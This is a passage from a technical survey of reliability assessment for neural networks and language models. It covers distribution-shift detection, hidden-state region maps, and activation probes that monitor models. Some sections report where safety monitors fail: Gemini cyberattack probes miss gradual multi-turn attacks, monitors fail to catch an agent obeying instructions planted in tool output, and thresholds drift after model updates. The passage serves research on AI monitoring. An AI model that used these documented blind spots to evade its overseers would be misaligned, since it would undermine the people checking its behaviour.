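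In one experiment, a network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 classified them with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Nothing in training had required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their activations almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. This resembles feature collapse, but here the unfamiliar images also look somewhat like familiar ones.

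To estimate how much information is missing in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of both ImageNet images and unfamiliar images. This gave it a large advantage over an ordinary detector, which is not trained on the unfamiliar images. It still could not fully separate the two groups on the harder sets. For the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, but strictly the result applies only to linear classifiers. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

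The activations often contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar input, but the detector gives it too little weight. When Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images to decide how many directions in activation space to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose the right directions without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

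A detector can rank inputs poorly even if it knows the distribution of familiar inputs perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), and the familiar data determine only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian distributions of variance 1, one with mean 0 for familiar inputs and one with mean 2 for unfamiliar inputs. A detector that uses the true density of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 on either side, although nearly all the unfamiliar inputs are above 0. Its AUROC is 0.855, compared with 0.921 for a detector that ignores the familiar density and ranks inputs by x alone.

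In their favor, these detectors do far better than chance on benchmarks and keep improving. Müller and Hein did not present their results as a reply to the criticism, but the results suggest that some failures come from a badly fitted model of the familiar data and are easy to fix. However, Li and colleagues found that a worse-fitting Gaussian model detected unfamiliar images better on ResNet-50. The two findings are compatible, since ResNet-50 is one of the few networks on which Müller and Hein's correction did not help (the miss rate rose from 49.5% to 52.0%). Li and colleagues also accept that training on more data and more classes generally improves detection.

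The benchmarks therefore show that distance is often informative, but they don't resolve the objection. An assessor can apply a miss rate measured on textures and house numbers to future inputs only if there is a reason to expect that those inputs will be equally easy to detect, and the familiar data can't provide that reason.

### When detection is learnable

The same difficulty appears in learning theory, which studies what an algorithm can be sure of achieving with a finite number of examples, and how its results improve as that number grows. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, consider a system whose next input is unfamiliar with probability α. If R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs, counting false alarms as errors, and R_out is the miss rate, the overall error rate is

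R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out.

The algorithm is trained only on familiar examples, without information about α or the unfamiliar distribution. Detection is learnable for a given set of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if a single algorithm approaches the lowest possible R on every pair in the set as its training data grow.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the best detection rule from familiar inputs alone for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because the two distributions can overlap. For example, the same vertical stroke may be a familiar digit 1 or an unfamiliar letter l. The best rule accepts the stroke if letters are rare and rejects it if they are common. An algorithm trained only on digits cannot learn how common letters are, however many digits it is given.

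Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a finite sample does not determine whether an input outside it is familiar. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain impossible in this case for sets of rules of limited complexity, such as those that a network of fixed size can represent. For fully connected networks, they prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the theorem does not guarantee that a practical amount of training data is enough, and even small colour photographs allow more combinations of pixel values than anyone could sample.

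Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic for practice. They allow the amount of training data needed to vary with the pair of distributions. Even then, a lack of overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar distributions doesn't guarantee that detection can be learned, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Detection can be learned if there is a gap between the distributions, meaning that every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every input the familiar distribution can produce. An algorithm can then accept any input within τ of a training input and reject everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false-alarm rate tends to zero as the training data grow.

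This is the nearest-activation detector with k = 1 and λ = τ, apart from the division by length. The detector is therefore certain to work under the theorem's two conditions, but both are demanding. The gap must exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and it did not exist for cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' network. The training data must also include a point within τ of almost every familiar input. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a fixed amount of data is enough if the familiar inputs lie within a bounded area. However, the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover such an area can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the number of cells does.

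### Language models

Distance-based detectors also work on the activations of language models, with similar strengths and weaknesses. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested them on LayoutLMv3, which processes the text and layout of documents, and RoBERTa, which processes text. He removed one class from the training data, fine-tuned the model to recognise the others, and measured whether a detector could pick out the missing class. For LayoutLMv3, averaged over five training runs, the AUROCs were:

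| Missing document type | Mahalanobis | k-th nearest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | 0.937 | 0.924 |
| Form | 0.914 | 0.902 |
| Résumé | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Scientific | 0.862 | 0.849 |

RoBERTa learned to sort posts from internet discussion groups. When the group left out of training was about Mac hardware, every detector had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier trained with labelled examples from that group reached 0.882, so the activations contained much of the relevant information, but distance did not reveal it. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for images.

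Detectors that use only a model's class scores can fail too. Li and colleagues took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave it sentence pairs from two other datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the miss rates were above 95% and 92%. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would miss 95%. One dataset, SNLI, uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may classify many of its pairs correctly, and flagging those would be of little use.

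Balachandran found his main result through a mistake in a benchmark. An earlier test labeled memos as unfamiliar, although the model had been trained on them. On that test, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555, and a detector that measures how activations change when parts of the model are switched off scored 0.326, well below chance. The detectors had correctly scored the memos as familiar. After he removed memos from the training data and fine-tuned the model again, the second detector scored 0.911.

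He could correct the mistake because he knew exactly what was in the fine-tuning data. For a general-purpose model trained on much of the web, few people outside the developer can check whether a supposedly unfamiliar subject was absent from training. Even with complete access, the training distribution would be hard to define, because the developer decides what to gather, filter and repeat, and later stages of training add conversations and tasks with their own distributions. Whether an input counts as familiar also depends on the level of detail, since almost any subject appears somewhere in the data but almost every long prompt is a new combination of words.

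Familiarity is also a weaker sign of reliability for such a model. The model can often answer a new kind of question correctly, and it can repeat a misconception because that misconception appears so often in the training data.

An assessor can avoid the problem by instead measuring distance from prompts for which someone has already checked the model's answers. LoRA-BAM similarly compares questions with the fine-tuning data for one subject. A prompt that raises an alarm is far from all the checked prompts, so the error rate measured on them may not apply to it. The assessor can define the set of checked prompts exactly and keep it fixed. But a prompt that raises no alarm may still be harder than the checked prompts near it, for instance if it differs from them only in a number that changes the correct answer.

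## Dividing the hidden states of a language model into regions

An assessor who measures distance from checked prompts treats those prompts as one known region with a single error rate. A finer method divides a language model's hidden states into many regions and records how good the model's outputs were in each. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents the closest counterpart to cells for language models, but its method was designed to flag bad outputs, not to estimate a failure probability.

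### How LUNA builds its regions

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, so each answer leaves a trail of hidden states. LUNA turns many such trails into a map of regions:

1. It runs the model on a set of prompts and saves the hidden states for every token. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers per token.
2. It shortens these lists by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most and keeps only each state's position along the first K of them.
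3. It divides the shortened space, either with a grid that cuts each of the K components into M equal intervals or with an algorithm that clusters nearby states.
4. It counts the steps from one region to another. If 30 of the 100 steps out of region A lead to region B, the transition probability from A to B is 0.3. Together, the regions and these probabilities form a Markov chain.
5. It scores the outputs and gives each region the average score of the tokens in it, where every token has the score of its answer.

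For general-knowledge questions, the score was a fine-tuned GPT-3 model's estimate of the probability that an answer was true. For programming problems, it was 1 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise. To judge a new answer, LUNA averages the values of the regions that the model's hidden states pass through as it generates the answer. When a model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air, the region it reached at the word "denser" had a value of 0.01, and the average for the whole answer was 0.04.

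A grid that divides each of K components into M intervals has M^K regions. Three components with 5 intervals each give 125 regions, while 10 components with 10 intervals each give ten billion. Because the count grows exponentially with the number of components, as it does with the number of pixels, a grid is practical only with very few components. Discarding the rest puts two states that differ only in the discarded directions in the same region, even if that difference determines the correct answer. With clustering, the researcher chooses the number of regions directly. Song and colleagues used 200 to 600 clusters, so they could keep 512 to 2,048 components.

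### A region's average as a failure rate

Suppose every answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v_j be the average in region j. Then 1 − v_j is the share of the region's tokens that come from wrong answers, which corresponds to a cell's failure rate λ_i. If p_j is the share of all tokens that fall in region j, the sum

Σ p_j (1 − v_j)

has the same form as the cell-based sum. But it gives the share of tokens that belong to wrong answers, not the share of answers that are wrong. With two right answers of 10 tokens each and one wrong answer of 80, the sum is 0.8, although only a third of the answers are wrong.

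The cell-based sum also requires each input to belong to exactly one cell, but a 20-token answer can pass through 20 regions. Using one hidden state per prompt, such as the last one before the answer begins, places each prompt in exactly one region, so the sum applies again. This is more practical than treating every sequence of regions as a separate region, because 200 regions allow about 10⁴⁶ sequences for a 20-token answer. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) uses this initial hidden state to estimate how difficult a question is for the model.

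### Separate Markov chains for right and wrong answers

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, use the same kinds of region to detect hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. The simpler version of their method, PoLLMgraph, estimates one Markov chain from wrong answers and another from right ones, then calculates which chain is more likely to have produced a new answer's trail of regions. PoLLMgraph doesn't give each region a value.

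For example, suppose a trail goes from region A to B and then stays in B. If these two steps have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 in the chain for wrong answers, and 0.2 and 0.5 in the chain for right answers, the trail is 0.28 / 0.10 = 2.8 times as likely under the chain for wrong answers (assuming both chains are equally likely to start in A). If a third of all answers are wrong, the odds that this one is wrong rise from 0.5 to 1.4, which is equivalent to a probability of 58%.

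A Markov chain assumes that the next region depends only on the current one, but a language model's next hidden state depends on the entire text so far. The second version of PoLLMgraph is a hidden Markov model, which adds a layer of unobserved states that can represent some of this history. Zhu and colleagues fit the model to all the trails and count how often each unobserved state occurs in right and wrong answers. By default they use 1,024 components, 250 regions and 100 unobserved states.

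On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the simpler version had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 with a grid and 0.71 to 0.73 with clusters, across four 13-billion-parameter language models. The hidden Markov model reached 0.83 to 0.88 with either partition, so the choice of partition mattered much less. But when Zhu and colleagues trained it on a different set of questions and tested it on TruthfulQA, its AUROC fell to between 0.74 and 0.77, so what it had learned about the regions applied only partly to new kinds of question.

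### How much the partition changed LUNA's results

Song and colleagues tested LUNA on three models and seven datasets, with 180 combinations of partition, number of components and type of Markov model. They report AUROCs only for combinations in which normal and abnormal inputs had significantly different transition probabilities, so the ranges below exclude many combinations.

| Task and model | Combinations included | Mean AUROC | Range | Best partition |
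|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA, Alpaca-7B | 20% | 0.67 | 0.55–0.71 | grid, 125 regions |
| Faulty code on HumanEval, CodeLlama-13B | 64% | 0.69 | 0.52–0.90 | 600 clusters |
| Faulty code on MBPP, CodeLlama-13B | 49% | 0.67 | 0.54–0.73 | grid, 100,000 regions |
| Adversarial inputs, Alpaca-7B | 51% | 0.59 | 0.50–0.83 | grid, over 100 billion regions |
| Adversarial inputs, Llama2-7B | 51% | 0.62 | 0.50–0.80 | grid, 759,375 regions |

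No partition was best everywhere, and a poor choice could reduce detection to chance. The highest figures are probably optimistic because they are the best of many attempts, some on small datasets such as HumanEval, which contains only 164 problems. Song and colleagues also propose using measures of the map's quality to choose a combination. These measures picked the best combination for all four coding datasets, but they had been selected using the same results. Hidden Markov models were clearly better in PoLLMgraph but were not among LUNA's five best combinations for any task.

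LUNA gets its 0.83 for adversarial inputs by scoring each input on the transition probabilities along its trail, rather than on the regions' averages. This assumes that unusual steps indicate an unusual input. Even at 100 tokens each, the dataset's 11,484 inputs could reach fewer than one in 80,000 of the winning grid's regions. A partition can therefore be good for detection even when almost all of its regions have no data from which an assessor could estimate a failure rate.

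LUNA measures coverage as the number of new regions that test data reach, divided by the number of regions in the map, so lower is better. For clusters, a state counts as new if it is further from the centres than any training state was. For grids, it counts as new only if it falls outside the grid. The measure therefore does not count test tokens that land in empty regions inside the grid, where no training token has been. The measure also had no consistent relation to detection, with correlations with AUROC between −0.33 and 0.42. Estimating the probability of reaching an empty region requires a different calculation, based on how often each region occurs.

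### Clusters in later studies

More recent evidence on whether clusters separate right from wrong answers is mixed. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) calculated a hallucination rate for each cluster of hidden states. They chose the number of clusters that brought these rates closest to 0% or 100%, but still found no obvious pattern and only two clusters with slightly higher rates. This was a weak test, because they clustered states from different layers together and took their labels from GPT-4.1, which was right 75.2% of the time on a benchmark for recognising hallucinations. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports partial separation between answers with and without hallucinations, so many regions would still contain both.

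Hidden states may also add little information beyond what is in the model's output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the available information about a model's output into a strong error detector, then added hidden states. This raised the AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. PoLLMgraph's advantage over output-based methods was measured against simpler detectors, so it might be smaller against a detector like this one.

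### Sparse-autoencoder features as regions

Clusters have no labels, so an assessor who finds one where the model performs poorly still has to work out what its prompts have in common. A sparse autoencoder provides regions that are easier to interpret. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses one to find text on which two models perform differently. In its version, a feature's strength is max(0, w·x + b), where x is the vector being rewritten and w and b are learned, so each feature defines the region where w·x + b is positive. Another language model can then label the feature from text that activates it.

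Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, calculate a score for each feature c:

score_c = Σ m_i s_ci / Σ s_ci,

where m_i is the model's result on question i, from 0 to 1, and s_ci is the feature's average strength over the question's tokens. If a feature has strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three questions and the model gets only the second one wrong, the score is 0.7. One minus the score is a failure rate in which questions that activate the feature strongly count for more.

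Several features are usually active at once, so their regions overlap and the rates do not add up to a failure probability. An assessor could fix this by giving each question a weight of 1 and dividing it among the question's active features in proportion to their strengths. A feature's probability would then be its average share over the logged questions, and its failure rate would be the average of the failures, weighted by those shares. Multiplying each feature's probability by its failure rate and adding the results would again give the overall failure rate on those questions. The published scores do not include this step.

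Bohacek and colleagues also measure what a benchmark covers by dividing each feature's total strength on the benchmark by the average for all features. For Llama 3.1 8B, 314 features were almost entirely missing from a suite of ten benchmarks, including one for explaining why the assistant needs more information. They also found that SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, barely covers compilers and computer security, which is correct because none of its twelve source projects concerns either subject.

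These figures describe the benchmark, not the operational profile, and a missing feature matters for reliability only if it is common in use. An assessor could check this by running the same calculation on logged prompts. A low score may also mean that a feature happens to occur in hard questions. If the autoencoder has no feature for a concept, the method can't detect that the concept is missing. Bohacek and colleagues found similar themes with an autoencoder from a different model, but not the same individual features, so the number of missing features depends on which autoencoder is used.

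### What counts as one demand

A failure probability is a rate per demand, where a demand is one use of the system. A demand on an image classifier is one image, but a demand on a language model could be a token, an answer, a conversation or an agent's whole task. This choice can change the failure probability by a large factor.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses 2,700 test answers in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. Only 4.16% of the tokens were in such a passage, but 943 answers (35%) contained at least one. The answers averaged about 126 tokens, and if tokens were hallucinated independently at a rate of 4.16%, more than 99% of answers of that length would contain an error. The actual share is much lower because the errors cluster. In the training data, the probability that a token was hallucinated was 0.0044 after a correct token and 0.907 after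 a hallucinated one.

Counting tokens as tests would therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence. By the Rule of Three, 3,000 error-free tokens would seem to support a bound of 0.1%, but they make up about 24 answers of this length, which support a bound of only about 12% per answer.

Answers can also depend on one another. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, independence is a reasonable assumption if each task starts in a fresh session, but not for long conversations or agents, where earlier results remain in memory. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this dependence by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions in continuous conversations. They fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequence of right and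 wrong answers. For Claude's answers to reading and reasoning questions, the fitted model had three states with success rates of 0.950, 0.660 and 0.162, and the chance of staying in the same state from one question to the next was at least 94%.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that assuming answers are independent can make an assessor overconfident, because their model gave wider intervals for Claude's reliability on these questions than a model that makes this assumption. The principle is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Shuffling the results should remove any dependence on order, yet it widened the interval slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228, so the width seems to come mainly from having three states. The three-state model also predicted later answers hardly better than a one-state model. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say it is not direct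 evidence about real conversations.

For an agent, which completes a task in many steps, the difference can be even larger. The error rate per step doesn't determine how often tasks fail. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong and any wrong step spoils the task. If the errors are independent, 63% of 100-step tasks fail. If all the errors occur in the 10% of tasks where the agent has misread its instructions, and 10% of the steps in those tasks go wrong, the error rate per step is still 1% but only 10% of tasks fail. An agent may also correct a wrong step before it does any harm.

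A demand should begin with the system in a known starting state and end with a result that someone can judge. A question asked in a fresh session is one demand, and its result is the answer. For a chat, the demand is the whole conversation since the last reset, and for an agent, it is the whole task, including everything the agent reads along the way. The operational profile must then describe complete conversations or tasks, which take more effort to test than single prompts. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues object that a single result per session hides how failures develop. An assessor can still record each answer to study how failures develop, while counting only sessions as independent trials. Even sessions are not fully independent if the same user returns with similar requests or the agent keeps notes between tasks.

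The regions also have to match the demand. The hidden state at the end of a prompt can place a single question in a region, but it can't place an agent's whole task, because the first prompt doesn't contain the files and web pages the agent will read later. *DialFork* (2026) clusters whole turns of a conversation instead of tokens and flags improbable transitions between turns. However, it represents the turns with separate embedding models, so its regions group turns by their text and not by how the assessed model processes them.

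## Probes that monitor language models

To build a probe, developers choose a property, such as "this prompt asks for help with a cyberattack", collect labelled examples with and without it, and fit a boundary between the two groups of activations. Clustering divides hidden states without using labels, so an assessor must then find out which clusters contain failures.

### How a linear probe works

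The developers first choose a layer, often one near the middle of the model, and save its activations for every token of the example prompts. Because prompts differ in length, they then pool each prompt's token activations, combining them into a single list of numbers. The simplest method averages over all tokens. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, predict whether an AI agent's next step requires a tool from the average over the last 32 tokens before the agent acts.

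If h is the pooled activation, a linear probe computes the score

s = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that this probability is high for examples with the property and low for the others. Tatsat and Shater apply the same formula to sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations, which makes it easier to see what caused an alarm.

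Finally, the developers set a threshold, and the system raises an alarm when the probability exceeds it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A prompt whose two tokens have activations (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) has an average of (1, 0.5), a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. The system raises an alarm for this prompt at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering b. Both move the boundary parallel to itself.

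### Two regions without a measure of familiarity

The probe's boundary is a line when there are two neurons and a hyperplane when there are more. It divides activation space into two regions that extend without limit, so every activation falls within the probe's regions. Recorded patterns and balls around training activations each cover only a small part of the space, so a new input's activation can fall outside all of them.

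A probe's score therefore doesn't show whether an input is familiar. In the example, adding any multiple of (1, 2) to an activation leaves the score unchanged, so (11, 20.5) has the same score of 0.5 as (1, 0.5), even if no training prompt produced an activation near it. The activation (100, 0.5) scores 198.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of almost 1. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, an activation can move any distance in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

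The inputs in each region also can differ in every respect except the labelled property. A probe for cyberattacks, for example, puts recipes, tax questions and requests for medical advice in the same region, and its output doesn't indicate whether the model answers them correctly.

### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. A probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The researchers estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to judge each prompt.

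The probes were trained mainly on short prompts and tested on longer ones. The long prompts consisted mostly of harmless code, often more than 900,000 tokens, and some included a harmful request. The multi-turn conversations began innocently and gradually became malicious. In the table, the miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that raise no alarm.

| Classifier | Misses, short | Misses, long | Misses, multi-turn | False alarms, long |
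|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. If 100 harmful tokens score +20 and 900,000 harmless tokens score −1, the average is −0.998. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the weights add up to one, so enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

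Using the highest score instead of an average solves this problem but raises more false alarms on long prompts, which have many more harmless passages that could resemble an attack. The highest moving average detected nearly all the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It does well on long prompts but misses about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. One reason may be that only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks.

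More varied training data can help. After training on long prompts, an attention probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but this training cost 22 times as much.

The best threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses, because attacks are rare. At the resulting threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack, a million prompts would produce about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones, so about 1.3% of the alarms would be correct.

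A second classifier can check such alarms. In a cascade, the system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and passes the remaining prompts to a language model. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

### A high AUROC with no detections

A probe can rank inputs well overall and still be useless at the threshold its developers need. For example, a probe might give eight of 100 safe inputs the highest scores, all the unsafe inputs the next highest, and the other 92 safe inputs the lowest. Its AUROC is 0.92 however many unsafe inputs there are, yet every threshold that flags no more than 5% of the safe inputs misses all the unsafe ones.

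*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for an AI agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent used tools whose output contained a planted instruction, and the monitors had to predict whether it would carry out that instruction. A monitor that used the average activation over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts. Gao then grouped ten attempts at the same task into a case. At the threshold intended for 5% false alarms, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once.

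The two figures use different units, and a false-alarm rate per attempt doesn't determine the rate per case. If 5% of safe attempts raise an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in ten safe attempts is 40% if the attempts are independent, but only 5% if all ten always raise alarms together.

The monitors also raised more false alarms on new cases than intended. Gao set the thresholds so that at most 10% of safe cases should raise an alarm. A monitor that used only the last token's activation flagged 14 of 75 safe test cases (18.7%), and one that combined this activation with the visible text flagged 15 (20.0%). Gao calculates that if the test cases had come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, so a shift in distribution is the most likely explanation.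 But the test was small, and Gao calls its support insufficient because the plan required 40 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction, and the test had fewer.

The same problem occurs with prompts from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from a curated collection. At its threshold, a linear probe for Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users.

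Gao's other tests were more encouraging. In one, monitors had to recognise prompts about high-stakes situations. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor that used only the text detected 38% of these prompts, and adding activations raised this to 64%. In another, monitors had to predict whether a model would refuse a request, and adding activations raised detection from 61% to 72%. The actual false-alarm rates stayed below 5% in both tests. Activations made the tasks easier, although a text monitor could in principle do as well, because the model computes its activations from the text.

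### How many safe examples a threshold needs

Suppose developers have n independent safe cases and want to be 95% confident that at most 10% of future safe cases will raise an alarm. The most cautious threshold they can take from the data is the highest of the n scores, so that only higher scores raise an alarm.

This threshold is too low if more than 10% of all safe cases score above it. For that to happen, all n cases must come from the lower-scoring 90%, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ:

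- With 23 cases, it is 0.9²³ = 0.089. The confidence is only 91%, even though none of the 23 raised an alarm.
- With 29 cases, it is 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. The confidence is just over 95%.

The Rule of Three approximates this calculation as 3/0.1 = 30 cases. Limiting false alarms to 5% requires 59 cases. With more data, developers can choose a lower threshold and detect more unsafe cases. Gao had 100 safe cases for the planted-instruction test, so the fifth-highest score could serve as the threshold for the 10% limit.

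Gao also tested an activation monitor on an agent that operates business software through a browser. The monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but the 23 independent safe cases were too few for any threshold to meet the requirement. The procedure therefore never raised an alarm, which is the only reason its false-alarm rate was zero. Repeating the same tasks would not have helped, because repetitions are not independent cases.

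The calculation limits only false alarms, so a threshold that meets the requirement may still miss every unsafe case. The result also assumes that future safe cases come from the same distribution, which was probably false in the planted-instruction test.

### Probes after a model update

Developers often update a model after training a probe for it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) updated two models in twelve ways and tested whether the original probes still worked. The probes covered four properties and six layers, and Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

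Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a large drop in a probe's AUROC in only 1.9% of cases and never brought it below 0.70. Fine-tuning with small added layers caused a large drop in 43% of cases, or 54% when the model had also been quantized, and left about one probe in seven below 0.70.

The effect also depended on the property that the probe detected. Across all updates, 57.1% of the probes for personal information had large drops, compared with 35.9% of those for harmful prompts, 21.0% of those for high-stakes prompts and 7.9% of those that distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that resembled them. One of the three fine-tuning tasks trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the high rate for those probes.

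The information was usually still in the updated model's activations. Probes that Duan retrained on that model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, under a fairly lenient standard that counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70.

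A probe's threshold can also stop working while its AUROC stays the same. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking doesn't change, but more safe prompts exceed the threshold. If the scores of safe prompts followed a normal distribution, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 15%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds for 1% false alarms and tested them in 18 comparisons between public models and their updated versions. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

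Developers can correct the false-alarm rate by running stored safe prompts through the new model and setting the threshold again. This worked in all nine comparisons in the first phase of the study. Shire and Kim also tested maps between old and new activations. With one kind of map, the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and with another kind in 13 of 27. A new threshold also changes the miss rate, so developers have to remeasure it on labelled harmful prompts.

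### Moving a probe to another model

A probe can't normally work on a different model, because the two models may have different numbers of neurons and the same position in the list may have a different meaning. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace each activation with its relations to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one vector g(x) and compute its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor aᵢ:

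rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ).

With 300 anchors, every model represents a prompt by 300 angles, however many neurons it has. The researchers train a linear probe on one model's angles and apply it unchanged to another's. The new model has to process the anchors once, but its outputs don't need labels.

For each kind of task, the transferred probes kept an average of at least 85% of the original AUROC's margin above 0.5. They predicted whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct with an AUROC of 0.780, about the same as ordinary probes trained on the new model (0.779).

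But some transfers failed. On the mathematics task, probes moved to GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.524, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, the average fell from 0.891 to 0.731. Losses at a threshold set for 10% false alarms were also larger than the AUROC indicates. Transfer saves developers from training a new probe, but they still need labelled examples from the new model to test for such failures.

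### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A probe can stay useful when its inputs change. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action, followed by distracting text and a question about one noun. A probe that used the model's hidden state to score each possible action often found the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. Disagreement between the probe and the model therefore separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.079 in AUROC.

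The researchers then kept the probes unchanged and changed the words, the kind of distracting text or the amount of it. The probes kept their advantage on all six models, averaging 0.100. When the researchers made two of these changes at once, the advantage remained on five of the six. The task was artificial, with one-word answers. The results also concern ranking, so they don't show whether a fixed threshold would have kept the same false-alarm rate.

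Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared monitors for a model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. Their linear probe estimates how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and needs only successful runs for training. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule. For example, if successful runs take 200 steps on average, 50% of the task should remain after 100 steps. If the probe estimates that 90% remains, the robot is 40 percentage points behind.

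The test used 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. The researchers trained the monitors on three of six tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for every possible split. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones.

| Monitor | Data it uses | All tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of image features | input | 0.881 | 0.667 |
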